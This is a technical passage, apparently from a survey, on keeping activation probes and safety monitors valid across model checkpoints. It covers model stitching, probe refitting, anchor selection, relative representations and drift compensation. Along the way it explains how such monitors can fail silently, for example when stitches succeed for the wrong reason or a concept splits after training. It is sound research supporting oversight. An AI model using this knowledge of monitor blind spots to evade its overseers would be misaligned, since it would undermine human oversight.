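If L(x) is the sender's activation at the cut and U stands for the receiver's upper layers, the joined network computes U(S(L(x))). Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the cost of the swap as

stitching penalty = (lowest loss of U(S(L(x))) over all allowed S) − (loss of the receiver)

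If the loss is the error rate, a penalty of 3 points means the receiver makes 3 more mistakes per 100 inputs with the sender's lower layers than with its own. The penalty is negative if the receiver does better with the sender's lower layers.

There are several ways to train S:

| What S learns to reproduce | Usual name | Labels needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answers | Task-loss matching, hard labels | Yes |
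| The receiver's output probabilities | Task-loss matching, soft labels | No |
| The receiver's activations at the cut | Direct matching | No |
| The receiver's activations at the cut and at later layers | Functional latent alignment | No |

Direct matching with an affine map is the closed-form regression from the previous section. The other three methods backpropagate the training signal through the receiver's upper layers.

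A stitching layer with too much capacity can learn the task by itself. Bansal and colleagues found that also fine-tuning the receiver's upper layers could produce a result that didn't distinguish a trained sender from an untrained one. They therefore kept S linear and used untrained senders as a baseline. These senders gave a high penalty, especially at deep cuts. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also proposes using untrained senders to gauge unwanted learning.

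Unlike CKA, stitching is directional. Joining new lower layers to old upper layers tests whether the old upper layers can still work on the new activations, and the reverse tests whether the new upper layers can still work on the old activations.

### What the first experiments found

Lenc and Vedaldi's joined networks were often nearly as accurate as the originals. When the cut was at an early layer, this could be true even if the sender had been trained on a different task, which suggests that early layers are fairly generic.

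Two groups independently took up the method in 2021. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues joined image networks that had the same design but started from different random weights. When they trained the stitching layer on the task loss, every joined network kept at least 80% of the receiving network's accuracy. Fitting the stitching layer directly to match the receiving network's activations worked well at many layers but failed badly at several others. Task-loss training was most stable when it started from the directly fitted solution.

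Bansal and colleagues found stitching penalties of at most about 3 points between networks trained from different random weights, and up to about 5 points between networks trained with labels and networks that had learned their features without labels. In one comparison of the second kind, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. They argue that some differences that lower CKA should not raise the stitching penalty. For example, adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a layer lowers CKA, but a stitching layer can discard them.

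One experiment joined lower layers from epochs 40, 80 and 160 of a single network's training (an epoch is one pass through the data) to the upper layers from epoch 80. The lower layers from epoch 160 still worked with the older upper layers, and the joined network performed better the longer its lower layers had been trained. Early layers also settled before later ones. These results are encouraging for comparing checkpoints, but the data and the task stayed the same, so there was little to make the network drop or redefine a concept.

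### Stitches that succeed for the wrong reason

A low penalty shows that some linear map makes the receiver work, but not that the sender represents the input as the receiver does. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found the first clear evidence of this problem in *Model Stitching*, where they joined layers at different depths, using 16 small image networks in every possible pairing. A sender's layer worked well with almost every earlier layer of the receiver, however far apart the two were, although the researchers had expected each layer to match only one or two layers at a similar depth.

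They considered that the networks might preserve more detail about the image than researchers had assumed, or that the stitching layer might produce unrealistic activations that happen to make the receiver give the right answers. To test the second explanation, they measured how far the stitched activations lay from the receiver's normal ones. The distances were usually larger than for a layer trained by direct matching, but not by enough to settle the question.

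Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence for hacking. They joined each network to itself at every pair of layers, where the best match for a layer should be that same layer. With task-loss matching, it was the best match for only 64% of layers in ResNet-18 image networks and 24% in small vision transformers. Direct matching scored 100% on both, as expected, because the identity map matches a layer to itself with no error.

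They then trained detectors to tell the receiver's normal activations from unusual ones. Although the joined networks were usually very accurate, in most cases the detectors could completely separate the activations produced by task-trained stitching layers from normal ones. Some stitching layers between identical layers started as the identity map but drifted to producing abnormal activations. Direct matching, by contrast, produced activations that looked normal when its accuracy was high.

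Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that stitching can succeed even when two networks rely on different features. They coloured the backgrounds of handwritten digit images, using a different colour for each digit. Then they joined a network that classified by colour to one that classified by shape. Wherever the two were joined, the combined network was more accurate on these images than the shape network alone.

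Next they removed the shapes. The sender had learned only from plain coloured images and the receiver only from grey digits, which it classified with 99.0% accuracy. After they trained the stitching layer on the plain colours, the joined network classified them with 100% accuracy at every cut.

Smith and colleagues found that a photograph classifier could accurately classify even random noise. They drew a random vector for each class, scattered noisy copies around it, and fed these copies to the classifier in place of a sender's activations. Accuracy was under 5% when the noise entered before the first or second block of layers, 97% before the third, and 100% at later points, compared with 76% on real photographs. The high accuracy was probably due to the clusters being well separated, since it fell when the researchers spread the noise more widely.

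In the experiment closest to a change of meaning, Smith and colleagues used one digit classifier as both sender and receiver. They trained the stitching layer with every label shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This also worked, especially at later cuts, which shows that a stitching layer can rename classes.

Some of these results are weaker than they sound. A birdsong network given lower layers from a photograph network classified ten kinds of photograph with 88% accuracy, compared with 78% on its own birdsong task. But it exceeded 78% only at the last cut, where the receiver contributes just its output layer. The joined network is then just a linear classifier on the photograph network's features. In the experiments with plain colours, noise and shifted labels, the stitching layer also learned a task that the receiver had never had. Those experiments show that a stitching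 layer can do this, but not that it usually does so between two checkpoints.

The result with coloured digits is harder to dismiss because that experiment kept the standard set-up. Suppose further training leads a network to recognise harmful requests by their alarming words instead of their intent. If every harmful anchor example also contains alarming words, the joined network will still pass the test.

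A failed stitch is also ambiguous. Balogh and Jelasity accept a failure of task-loss matching as evidence that two layers differ, but Smith and colleagues point out that training may have failed to find a good map that exists. A developer can reduce this doubt by first checking that the same training procedure works on a pair that should match, such as the old checkpoint joined to itself.

### Stricter tests

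Direct matching keeps the stitched activations realistic, but networks that rely on different cues can still appear similar. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* repeated the test with a sender that had learned to classify images by a single coloured pixel. At deep cuts, this sender appeared similar to an ordinary classifier under all four training targets in the table above.

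The proposed remedy uses the same kind of generated images as the paper's CKA comparison:

1. For each training image x, adjust random noise into an image x′ that gives the sender almost the same activation at the cut.
2. Train the stitching layer on the generated images, with the receiver's own response to x′ as the target.
3. Test the joined network on real images.

If both networks ignore the same details, the receiver responds to x′ much as it does to x, and the stitching layer learns a useful map. If the receiver relies on something that the sender ignores, x′ will usually lack it, so the targets are misleading and the joined network fails on real images. With this change, agreement between the pixel-based sender's joined network and the receiver fell to chance. Agreement fell much less for senders that differed from the receiver only in their random starting weights.

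The remedy does not work with hard labels, because x′ keeps the label of x regardless of the receiver's output. The experiments cover only image classifiers. Text would be harder because a developer can't adjust a token slightly, as they can a pixel, and has to replace it.

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, replaces only part of an activation instead of all of it. The method learns a rotation Q for each network that gathers the information relevant to behaviour into a few coordinates. It then copies those coordinates from a source activation h_s into a target activation h_t:

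h′ = Q_t⁻¹[(I − D)Q_t h_t + D Q_s h_s]

D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the chosen coordinates and zeros elsewhere, so the rest of the target activation is unchanged. The target network continues from h′, and training adjusts the rotations until the network behaves as if it had computed the copied information itself. Grant makes these swaps in both directions and within each network, and reports the accuracy of the worst direction.

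Ordinary stitching is easier to satisfy because S can use parts of the sender's activation that the sender itself never uses. S also needs to find only one workable activation for each answer. In small networks that count objects, stitching worked almost perfectly even when S could pass on only two dimensions, while the two-way swaps needed about four.

The swaps can also isolate one variable. Grant transferred only the number a network had counted, and found that networks trained on different counting tasks encoded it differently. In another test, he fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to be toxic or nontoxic. Swaps between two toxic copies worked better than swaps between a toxic and a nontoxic copy, but swaps between two nontoxic copies did not differ significantly from the mixed swaps. The method requires examples of how the network should behave after each swap,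 and the chosen coordinates may still contain irrelevant information.

### Carrying features between language models

Chen and colleagues tested stitching on pairs of language models from the same family. They trained affine maps by direct matching on web text and measured the joined models' next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Small lower layers, large upper layers | Large lower layers, small upper layers |
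|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

A rise in loss of 0.92, as for Gemma's large upper layers, means the model lowers the probability it assigns to the correct token by a factor of about 2.5 on average (e^0.92 ≈ 2.5, using the geometric mean). The GPT-2 pair did best relative to its sender, since the joined model matched the smaller model's loss.

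The same maps carried steering directions that make Gemma answer in another language. The table gives the percentage of replies in that language.

| Language | 9B, own direction | 9B, carried from 2B | 2B, own direction | 2B, carried from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |

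Greek steering worked very well in both models, but almost none of the effect remained when the direction was mapped from 2B to 9B. Languages that were more common in web text tended to transfer better. This is consistent with direct matching, because a rare language adds little to the total error that the map minimises. A transferred direction can also work better than the model's own, as it did by a wide margin for French in the 9B model (see the French row).

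Steering directions for other instructions, such as how to format a reply, transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they took the directions from the last token of a chat-format prompt but trained the map on text without chat markers. A developer whose probes read that position, as Duan's do, should therefore include chat-format prompts when fitting a map.

They also carried over whole sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into thousands of features that are mostly inactive at any one time. The share of variance that the autoencoder failed to explain rose from 0.21 to 0.42 for Gemma, from 0.17 to 0.52 for Pythia and from 0.11 to 0.39 for GPT-2. Part of the loss occurs because an autoencoder from a narrower model cannot cover every dimension of a wider one. Two checkpoints of one network have the same width, so they do not have this problem. Training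 that started from the carried Pythia autoencoder still reached high accuracy with 30–50% less computation than training from scratch.

Features for sentence structure, such as the comma in a list, mostly carried over. Features for particular subjects tended either to carry over well or to fail almost completely. Harmfulness is closer to a subject than to punctuation, so a good average across features is weak evidence that a harmfulness feature carried over.

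### Measuring one concept

Suppose a concept affects the correct answer for a share p of the test inputs. The overall penalty is then

penalty = p × (loss on those inputs) + (1 − p) × (loss on all others)

In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 prompts, 100 depend on the concept. The old network correctly answers 95% of those 100 and 95% of the other 9,900, or 9,500 prompts in total. A developer then joins the new network's lower layers to the old network's upper layers. The joined network still answers 95% of the other 9,900 prompts correctly, but only 5 of the 100 that depend on the concept. It therefore answers 9,405 + 5 = 9,410 prompts correctly, and overall accuracy falls from 95% to 94.1%.

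The concept is almost gone, but the penalty is only 0.9 points. The penalty could not have exceeded 1 point, while Bansal and colleagues found penalties of up to 3 points between networks they considered equivalent. If the stitching layer also raised accuracy on the other prompts to 96%, the total would be 9,509, and the joined network would look slightly better than the original. Smith and colleagues saw a gain when they joined a network to itself.

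The remedy is to measure only behaviour that depends on the concept. The developer collects pairs of prompts that are alike except for the concept, such as harmful requests and harmless ones with similar wording, and computes

concept effect = (refusal rate on harmful prompts) − (refusal rate on their harmless partners)

If the old network refuses 92% of the harmful prompts and 4% of their partners, the effect is 88 percentage points. If the joined network refuses 30% and 6%, the effect is 24 points, or 27% of the original. Subtracting the refusal rate on the partners prevents a network that refuses nearly everything from scoring well.

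Running the test in both directions can also show where a change happened. Suppose the new network has stopped refusing harmful requests, and its concept effect is only 10 points. The table gives made-up results for two possible causes.

| Lower layers | Upper layers | Effect if the upper layers stopped using the concept | Effect if the lower layers stopped supplying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 88 | 88 |
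| New | New | 10 | 10 |
| New | Old | 85 | 12 |
| Old | New | 12 | 83 |

A probe below the cut can detect the second cause but not the first, because the concept is still readable there in the first case. If both parts have changed, both joined networks may fail. A low score for new lower layers with old upper layers does not prove that the concept was erased, since it may have changed in a way that a linear map cannot capture.

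The choice of training data decides how much these numbers are worth. If the developer trains the stitching layer on refusals, it can learn the concept from those examples, much as a refitted probe would. Direct matching on ordinary text, with some unlabelled text about the concept, avoids this. The paired prompts should stay out of the training set. Three comparisons help to interpret the result:

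- The old checkpoint joined to itself by the same procedure. This shows how much the stitching layer alone changes the effect.
- An untrained network as the sender. The effect should be close to zero.
- The two checkpoints joined with no stitching layer at all. Bansal and colleagues reject this for separately trained networks, whose coordinates need not correspond, but checkpoints of one network often still share theirs. If the effect survives, the old upper layers can use the concept where it now lies. Laubrock's copying of activations between checkpoints was a test of this kind.

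Stitching can also keep an old probe in use above the cut. If the probe reads layer 20 and the cut is at layer 12, the developer runs the new network up to layer 12, applies the stitching layer, continues through the old layers 13 to 20, and uses the probe unchanged. This requires running eight extra layers for every input, whereas a probe carried over by an alignment map requires no extra computation. Training the stitching layer on task loss is a poor choice for this purpose, because the developer validated the probe on normal activations, and Balogh and Jelasity found that stitching layers trained this way often produce abnormal ones.

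To look for a change of meaning, the developer scores the disputed examples separately. Suppose the old network answers the question about how a data breach worked, but joining the new lower layers to the old upper layers produces a refusal, while answers to the clear pairs stay the same. This means the new lower layers represent the question in a way that the old upper layers treat as harmful. If the meaning changed only in the upper layers, this joined network will still answer the question, and the refusal will appear only when the old lower layers are joined to the new upper layers. As with an alignment map, the disputed examples must stay out of the training set, or the stitching layer could learn to cancel the change.

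## Finding the concept again with labelled examples

A developer who has kept labelled anchor examples can look for the concept in the new activations without using the old readout. Because people supply the labels, this works even if nobody saved the old weights. The result depends on how many anchors there are and how well the developer chose them. A fitting procedure returns a direction even if the network no longer has the concept.

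### The procedure

1. Divide the anchors into three sets: one for fitting, one for choosing settings and one for testing. Keep related examples together, as Duan did with prompts that shared a template or belonged to a pair.
2. Run the anchors through the new checkpoint and record their activations at several layers.
3. At each layer, estimate a direction w from the fitting set.
4. Choose the layer and any penalty by AUC on the second set.
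5. Set a fresh threshold T, using ordinary harmless inputs that played no part in the fitting.
6. Measure AUC and recall once on the test set.

A refitted probe needs a new threshold because the length of w is arbitrary. Doubling w and b doubles every score without changing the ranking. The new threshold also has sampling error. If it is set for a 1% false-positive rate on 1,000 harmless inputs, the true rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases. With 5,000 inputs, the range is 0.7–1.3%. Resetting the threshold can matter more than refitting the direction, since refitting changed AUC by a median of no more than 0.01 after the updates that Shire and Kim studied.

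### Three ways to estimate the direction

The simplest estimate is the difference of class means, where m₁ is the average activation of the positive anchors and m₀ that of the negatives:

w = m₁ − m₀

This ignores how much the activations vary within each class. Suppose a layer has two independent coordinates with within-class variances of 9 and 1, and the class averages differ by (3, 1). The difference of means puts most of its weight on the noisy first coordinate and has an AUC of 0.78. Dividing each coordinate by its variance gives w = (0.33, 1) and an AUC of 0.84. The general form of this correction is the regularised discriminant

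w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

where Σ is the covariance of the activations within a class, averaged over the two classes. With λ = 0 this is Fisher's discriminant, which no other readout can beat if both classes are bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance. As λ grows, w turns towards the difference of means.

When a layer has thousands of coordinates, they usually outnumber the anchors, so Σ has no inverse and λ has to be above zero. Sadeghi and Becker point out that shrinking λ towards zero then leads to a direction along which the fitting anchors of each class do not vary at all, rather than to Fisher's discriminant. Every positive fitting anchor gets one score and every negative one gets another, but this perfect separation may not hold for new inputs. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in multiples of the average variance per coordinate, because that average was about 0.01 in their Llama model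 and 4,000–7,000 in Gemma.

Logistic regression chooses w and b to make the anchors' labels as probable as possible. It does not assume bell-shaped classes, but with few anchors and a weak penalty on the size of w, it has a similar problem because many directions separate the fitting set perfectly. *RAPTOR* (2026) recommends a penalty tuned on held-out examples to make the direction more stable.

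| Estimator | When to prefer it |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | Few anchors, steering, or measuring how far a concept has moved |
| Regularised discriminant | More anchors, and noise that is much larger along some directions than others |
| Penalised logistic regression | Enough anchors to tune the penalty, and classes with unequal or irregular spread |

The advice on steering comes from Sadeghi and Becker, who compared directions ranging from the discriminant to the difference of means. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference of means as the best probing directions were.

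The discriminant can give a misleading measure of a concept's movement because it also depends on the noise. If further training lowers the first variance in the example from 9 to 1, the discriminant turns by 53°, from (0.33, 1) to (3, 1), although neither class average has moved. A developer should therefore use the same estimator at both checkpoints, preferably the difference of means.

### Choosing the layer

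AUC on anchors similar to the fitting set is a poor guide to the best layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained truth probes on simple factual statements, and they were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated versions of the statements, the probes from layers 4–10 had an AUC close to 0, so they ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both forms. The anchors used to choose a layer should therefore include kinds of examples that the fitting set lacks.

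The layer with the widest separation between the classes may not be the best choice either. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) studied 17 concepts in 29 language models and tested directions by deleting them from the activations. In 69% of the 493 cases, a direction from just after the layers where the concept forms suppressed it more than the direction from the layer of widest separation. Compared with directions from other layers at a similar depth, the later direction did better in 53% of cases, no better than chance. The advantage therefore seems to come from depth, and deleting a direction late also leaves the network fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept.

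### How sampling error falls with the number of anchors

Let δ be the true difference between the class averages, and suppose the developer draws n independent anchors for each class. Each estimated average has an expected squared error of tr(Σ)/n, where tr(Σ) is the total within-class variance. The errors of the two averages are independent, so the estimated direction is δ + e, with

expected ‖e‖² = 2 tr(Σ)/n

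In a wide layer the error usually spreads over many directions, and little of it lies along δ. The estimate then has a squared length of about ‖δ‖² + 2 tr(Σ)/n, and its dot product with δ is about ‖δ‖². Writing q for 2 tr(Σ)/‖δ‖² gives

cosine with the true direction ≈ 1/√(1 + q/n)

Two estimates from separate sets of anchors each have an error of this size, so they agree less well with each other than with the truth:

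cosine between two estimates ≈ 1/(1 + q/n)

Take a layer with a total within-class variance of 400 and class averages that lie 4 apart, so that q = 2·400/16 = 50.

| Anchors per class | Cosine with the true direction | Cosine between two estimates | Apparent rotation in an unchanged network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 60° |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 37° |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 18° |
| 5,000 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 8° |

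Once n is well above q, the angle shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many anchors.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of an estimated direction falls in proportion to 1/N for logistic regression, support vector machines and the difference of means, where N is the number of randomly drawn negative examples. They confirmed this on images, text, tables and combined image–text models. The difference of means was the most stable for a given amount of computation. They kept the positive examples fixed, however, so their result leaves out the error that comes from having few positives. With 50 positives and unlimited negatives, the squared error of the difference of means is still tr(Σ)/50, half of what it would be with 50 of each.

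The number of anchors needed varies with the concept. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), directions computed from 100 pairs of examples had a cosine above 0.9 with a 500-pair reference for most datasets, and 150 pairs gave more than 0.95. If the smaller sets came from the same 500 pairs, these figures slightly overstate the match with the true direction. By the formula above, a cosine of 0.90 would then correspond to about 0.87 with the true direction.

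### The noise floor

A developer can measure this error by splitting the anchors in half, estimating the direction from each half at the same checkpoint, and taking the cosine between the two estimates. Both estimates come from the same model, so a similar cosine between checkpoints is not evidence that the direction has rotated.

Henry used this check in a study that compares layers within each network rather than checkpoints. Across seven models, the split-half cosine ranged from 0.966 to 0.975, with a mean of 0.970 (an angle of 14°). The directions at the start and end of the layers where a concept forms had a mean cosine of only 0.285. Sampling error is unlikely to explain so large a gap, but Henry measured the split-half cosine where the separation was widest, and estimates from the first layer where the concept forms are probably noisier. In an eighth model, Gemma-2-2B, the split-half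 cosine was only 0.760 (41°), so sampling error alone could produce an apparent turn of 35° in that model.

Using the same anchors at both checkpoints introduces the opposite bias and makes a turn look smaller than it is, because the two estimates share much of their sampling error. In an unchanged network, their cosine is exactly 1, however few anchors there are. Suppose the concept direction turns by 60° while the rest of the layer stays the same. With 50 anchors per class and q = 50, the expected cosine is (0.5 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.75, so the turn looks like 41°.

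Crossing the halves avoids both problems:

1. Split the anchors at random into halves A and B, keeping pairs together.
2. Compute the split-half cosine at each checkpoint, c_old and c_new.
3. Take the cosine between the old direction from A and the new one from B, do the same with A and B exchanged, and average the two to get c_cross.
4. Estimate the true cosine as c_cross/√(c_old·c_new).
5. Repeat over many random splits and average.

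If both floors are 0.80 and c_cross is 0.72, the estimated true cosine is 0.90. This corresponds to a rotation of about 26°, whereas the raw cosine would give 44°. An estimate near or above 1 gives no evidence of rotation. The correction becomes unreliable when the floors are low, because it divides one noisy number by another.

The developer should keep the sign of the cosine. Henry used absolute values, which treat a complete reversal as no change, even though a reversed probe ranks all inputs in reverse order.

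### Choosing the anchors

Good anchors come in matched pairs that differ only in the concept, such as a request to break into someone else's account and a request to recover one's own. Matching stops the probe from relying on topic, length or style, and it also reduces sampling error. If the two members of a pair share 80% of their variation, that shared part cancels when the developer subtracts one activation from the other. The squared error falls to a fifth, so 200 pairs give as accurate an estimate as 1,000 unmatched anchors per class.

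The negative examples determine which distinction the probe learns. In Henry's data, the negatives for moral value were morally bad passages instead of morally neutral ones, so the direction ran from bad to good and did not mark whether a passage had moral content. A probe separates such pairs perfectly, and the problem was found only when human raters checked 180 pairs. For another concept, about 72% of the pairs had reversed labels. Errors at that rate reverse the difference of means and shrink it to 44% of its proper length (0.72 − 0.28), which the absolute value of a cosine would not show. Henry corrected those labels before his final analysis.

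Anchors should also cover the kinds of examples that matter in use. For harmful requests, these include different subjects, indirect wording, several languages and the prompt formats real users write. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which two example sets for the same concept gave directions with low cosine similarity. If a developer changes the anchors between checkpoints, the resulting difference in direction can look like a change in the network.

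The labels must come from outside the network under study. If the new checkpoint is used to label the anchors, the refitted probe will match those labels even if the network's version of the concept has changed. Using the network's refusals as labels for harmfulness has the same flaw. A separate model can help with labelling, provided its version stays fixed and people check a sample of its labels against the written definition. Labels for a concept about the network's own behaviour, such as whether its answer will be correct, do depend on its outputs, so someone has to judge the answers again at every checkpoint.

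### Describing each input by its similarity to anchors

Anchors can also replace the network's coordinates. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, describe an input by how similar its activation h is to those of k anchors, a₁ to a_k:

r = (cos(h, a₁), …, cos(h, a_k))

A developer fits the probe to r instead of h. At a new checkpoint, they run the same anchors through the network, compute r from the new activations, and leave the probe unchanged. The developer needs labels only to fit the probe initially, not for the anchors.

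Rotating a layer doesn't change the angles between activations, so r stays the same. In the toy monitor from the first section, take the bomb request (3, 1) and the cake recipe (1, 2) as anchors. The data-breach question, at (1, 1), has similarities of 0.89 and 0.95 to them. A quarter turn moves the three activations to (−1, 3), (−2, 1) and (−1, 1), but the similarities are the same. Rescaling the whole layer doesn't change them either. However, adding 4 to the first coordinate of every activation changes the similarities to 1.00 and 0.98, so the developer should subtract each checkpoint's mean activation before computing the similarities.

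Moschella and colleagues tested this on networks with different training. They fitted a sentiment classifier to an English model's activations and applied it to Spanish reviews. It scored 44 out of 100 on a Spanish model's raw activations and 83 on similarities to translated anchors. For Japanese the scores were 49 and 66, and for English itself the score was 90. The method did worse when there were fewer anchors than coordinates in the layer. In one image test, a classifier fitted to such a layer fell from 80 to between 53 and 60 when given similarities from other networks.

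The number of anchors matters because any part of an activation perpendicular to all of them has almost no effect on r. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) notes that redundant anchors waste coordinates, and builds better anchors by learning weighted averages of the available examples. It also replaces the cosine with the product hᵀC⁻¹a, where C is the covariance of the activations, computed separately for each checkpoint. This product stays the same under any invertible linear map, including uneven stretching, but it gives weak, noisy directions as much weight as strong ones.

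Bakker and Louizos applied the idea to monitors for language models in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They join the activations from all layers into one long vector and measure its angle to 300 or 600 anchors, so nobody has to choose a layer. Within one model, the resulting probes were about as good as ordinary ones. When moved to a different model, they kept on average at least 85% of their above-chance AUC, but the loss varied widely. For predicting the correct answer to two-choice questions, AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.959 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, but from 0.891 to 0.725 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

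Two checkpoints of one network are an easier case, and these probes held up better than ordinary ones after model updates. But Bakker and Louizos also found that a transferred probe could fail on a property that a new probe trained on the receiving model read well. Joining the layers may contribute to this failure, since layers with large activations dominate the angle. Developers also have to set up the method before further training begins, because they cannot convert an old probe to similarities without the old activations.

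A change of meaning can show up in the scores of disputed examples. If the data-breach question moves towards the harmful anchors, its similarities to the anchors change, and so does its score. Clear cases make better anchors here, because when a disputed example is itself an anchor, its movement changes one coordinate for every input and is harder to interpret.

### Updating class averages when the old examples are gone

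Researchers in continual learning, the study of networks that learn a series of tasks, are often not allowed to keep old data. They store the average activation of each class and assign a new input to the class with the nearest average. When the network learns more classes, the stored averages go out of date. A concept readout can use the same approach with two averages, one for inputs with the concept and one for inputs without it.

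Yu, Twardowski and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*, estimate how far an old average μ has moved from the movement of the new training data near it:

1. Before training on the new task, record the activation zᵢ of each new example. Afterwards, record it again and subtract to get the drift dᵢ.
2. Give each example the weight ωᵢ = exp(−‖zᵢ − μ‖²/2σ²), where zᵢ is the activation before training and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
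3. Move the old average by the weighted mean drift, Σωᵢdᵢ / Σωᵢ.

With σ = 1, an example at distance 1 from μ has a weight of 0.61, and one at distance 2 has 0.14. If the first moved by (1, 0) and the second by (0, 1), the average moves by (0.82, 0.18). For a difference-of-means readout, w changes only if the positive and negative averages move differently. A very large σ moves both averages by the same amount in the same direction, so w doesn't change.

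Yu and colleagues trained a network on 200 bird species in six stages. Average accuracy at the end was 37.4% with plain fine-tuning and 49.3% with drift compensation, while a network frozen after the first stage reached 50.3%. Combining compensation with a penalty on changes to important weights gave 56.4%, compared with 54.2% for the penalty alone. A developer who needs further training cannot freeze the network, but the comparison with a frozen network shows how much error remains after compensation.

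The method assumes that an old average moves as nearby new examples do. *PTMs-TSCIL Pre-Trained Models Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) warns that this assumption fails when drift is not a local shift, for example when activations change scale. If training doubles every activation, an old average at (4, 0) should move to (8, 0). But if the nearest new examples start around (2, 0), they move by only 2, so the method puts the average at (6, 0).

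*Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation* (2024) instead uses the new data to learn a forward alignment map, from old activations to new ones, and applies it to the stored averages. If the map is a matrix F, the difference of means becomes Fm₁ − Fm₀ = F(m₁ − m₀). This is the same rule as for steering directions, and it is correct here because the developer maps the averages and rebuilds the probe from them. If the map is nonlinear, mapping an average generally gives a different result from averaging the mapped examples, so some error remains even if the map is perfect for every example.

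Later versions also update each class's covariance, which a discriminant needs. *Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) calibrates both means and covariances. *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (2025) alters new images until they resemble an old class, to make up for the shortage of nearby data. It measures how these images move, shifts the old class mean by the same amount, and fits a matrix W that turns the old covariance Σ into WΣWᵀ.

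*Two-Way Is Better Than One* (Xu and Krawczyk, 2026) introduces the newest method, BiCyc. While the network is training, BiCyc learns a map from old activations to new ones and a map from new to old, and penalises the pair if applying one after the other does not return the original activation. The table gives final accuracy over all classes in the paper's comparison, which splits the classes into ten tasks.

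| Method | How it updates old classes | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDC (2020) | Weighted drift of nearby new data | 40.6% | 29.5% |
| LDC (2024) | Learned map applied to averages | 45.4% | 34.2% |
| ADC (2024) | Drift of new images altered to resemble old classes | 46.5% | 32.3% |
| AdaGauss (2024) | Learned map applied to averages and covariances | 46.8% | 32.9% |
| DPCR (2025) | Shift estimated from stored statistics, then a refitted classifier | 50.2% | 34.3% |
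| BiCyc (2026) | Two maps learned during training | 50.6% | 35.4% |

BiCyc's lead over DPCR on CIFAR-100 is smaller than the variation between runs. With 20 tasks, its accuracy fell to 41.5%, as errors in the averages can build up with each update. Replacing its small neural networks with linear maps lowered accuracy by about 4 points, which suggests that drift was not the same everywhere, although the linear maps also had fewer parameters.

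These image networks learned almost everything from scratch, so their activations moved a lot. When Xu and Krawczyk started from a pretrained network, drift was smaller and BiCyc had little or no advantage. BiCyc also requires control over the training, while SDC and LDC need only the two checkpoints and the new data.

None of these methods uses an old example again. If training redefines or erases an old class without moving the nearby new data in the same way, the updated average will still look normal. A developer who has kept even a small set of anchors should use them to check the average.

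### Whether a refit has found the same concept

Refitting a probe finds the direction that best fits the labels, even if the network no longer represents the concept with a single coordinate. Suppose the old network had one coordinate for harm, which rose for requests about weapons, fraud and poisons, and further training replaced it with a separate coordinate for each subject. If the anchors cover only weapons and fraud, the refitted probe adds those two coordinates together. It separates new requests about weapons and fraud from harmless ones perfectly, but scores requests about poisons as harmless.

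High accuracy on held-out anchors does not rule this out if those anchors cover the same subjects as the fitting set. So the success of Duan's refitted probes does not show that his fine-tuned models still had the same concept.

Leaving out one kind of instance at a time is a stricter test. The developer fits the probe on weapons and fraud, tests it on poisons, and repeats this for each subject at both checkpoints. If AUC on the omitted subject falls from 0.95 at the old checkpoint to 0.55 at the new one, while the ordinary refit stays at 0.95, the concept has probably split into separate directions. The developer needs the old checkpoint's results for comparison because some kinds may never have shared a direction, as with the plain and negated statements in early layers.

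A second check is to fit a probe to an arbitrary grouping of the same material, such as weapons requests and cake recipes versus fraud requests and travel questions. If this probe is as accurate as the harm probe, the harm probe's accuracy may reflect only that the network distinguishes between topics.

Refitting can also hide a change of meaning if the fitting set includes the disputed examples. These should be held out, as with alignment maps and stitching layers, and there must be enough of them to tell a real change from chance. A probe fitted only on clear cases can still give the old answer on the disputed ones if it has learned a different distinction that happens to agree with the old definition.

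## Following individual features through training with shared dictionaries

A refitted probe returns one direction even if the concept has split into several. Dictionary methods instead break a layer's activations down, without using labels, into thousands of features, each with its own direction. The developer then looks for the concept among them. A crosscoder does this for several checkpoints together, so each feature can be followed through training even though it has a separate direction at every checkpoint.

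### Sparse autoencoders and the matching problem

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation h from a few active features:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

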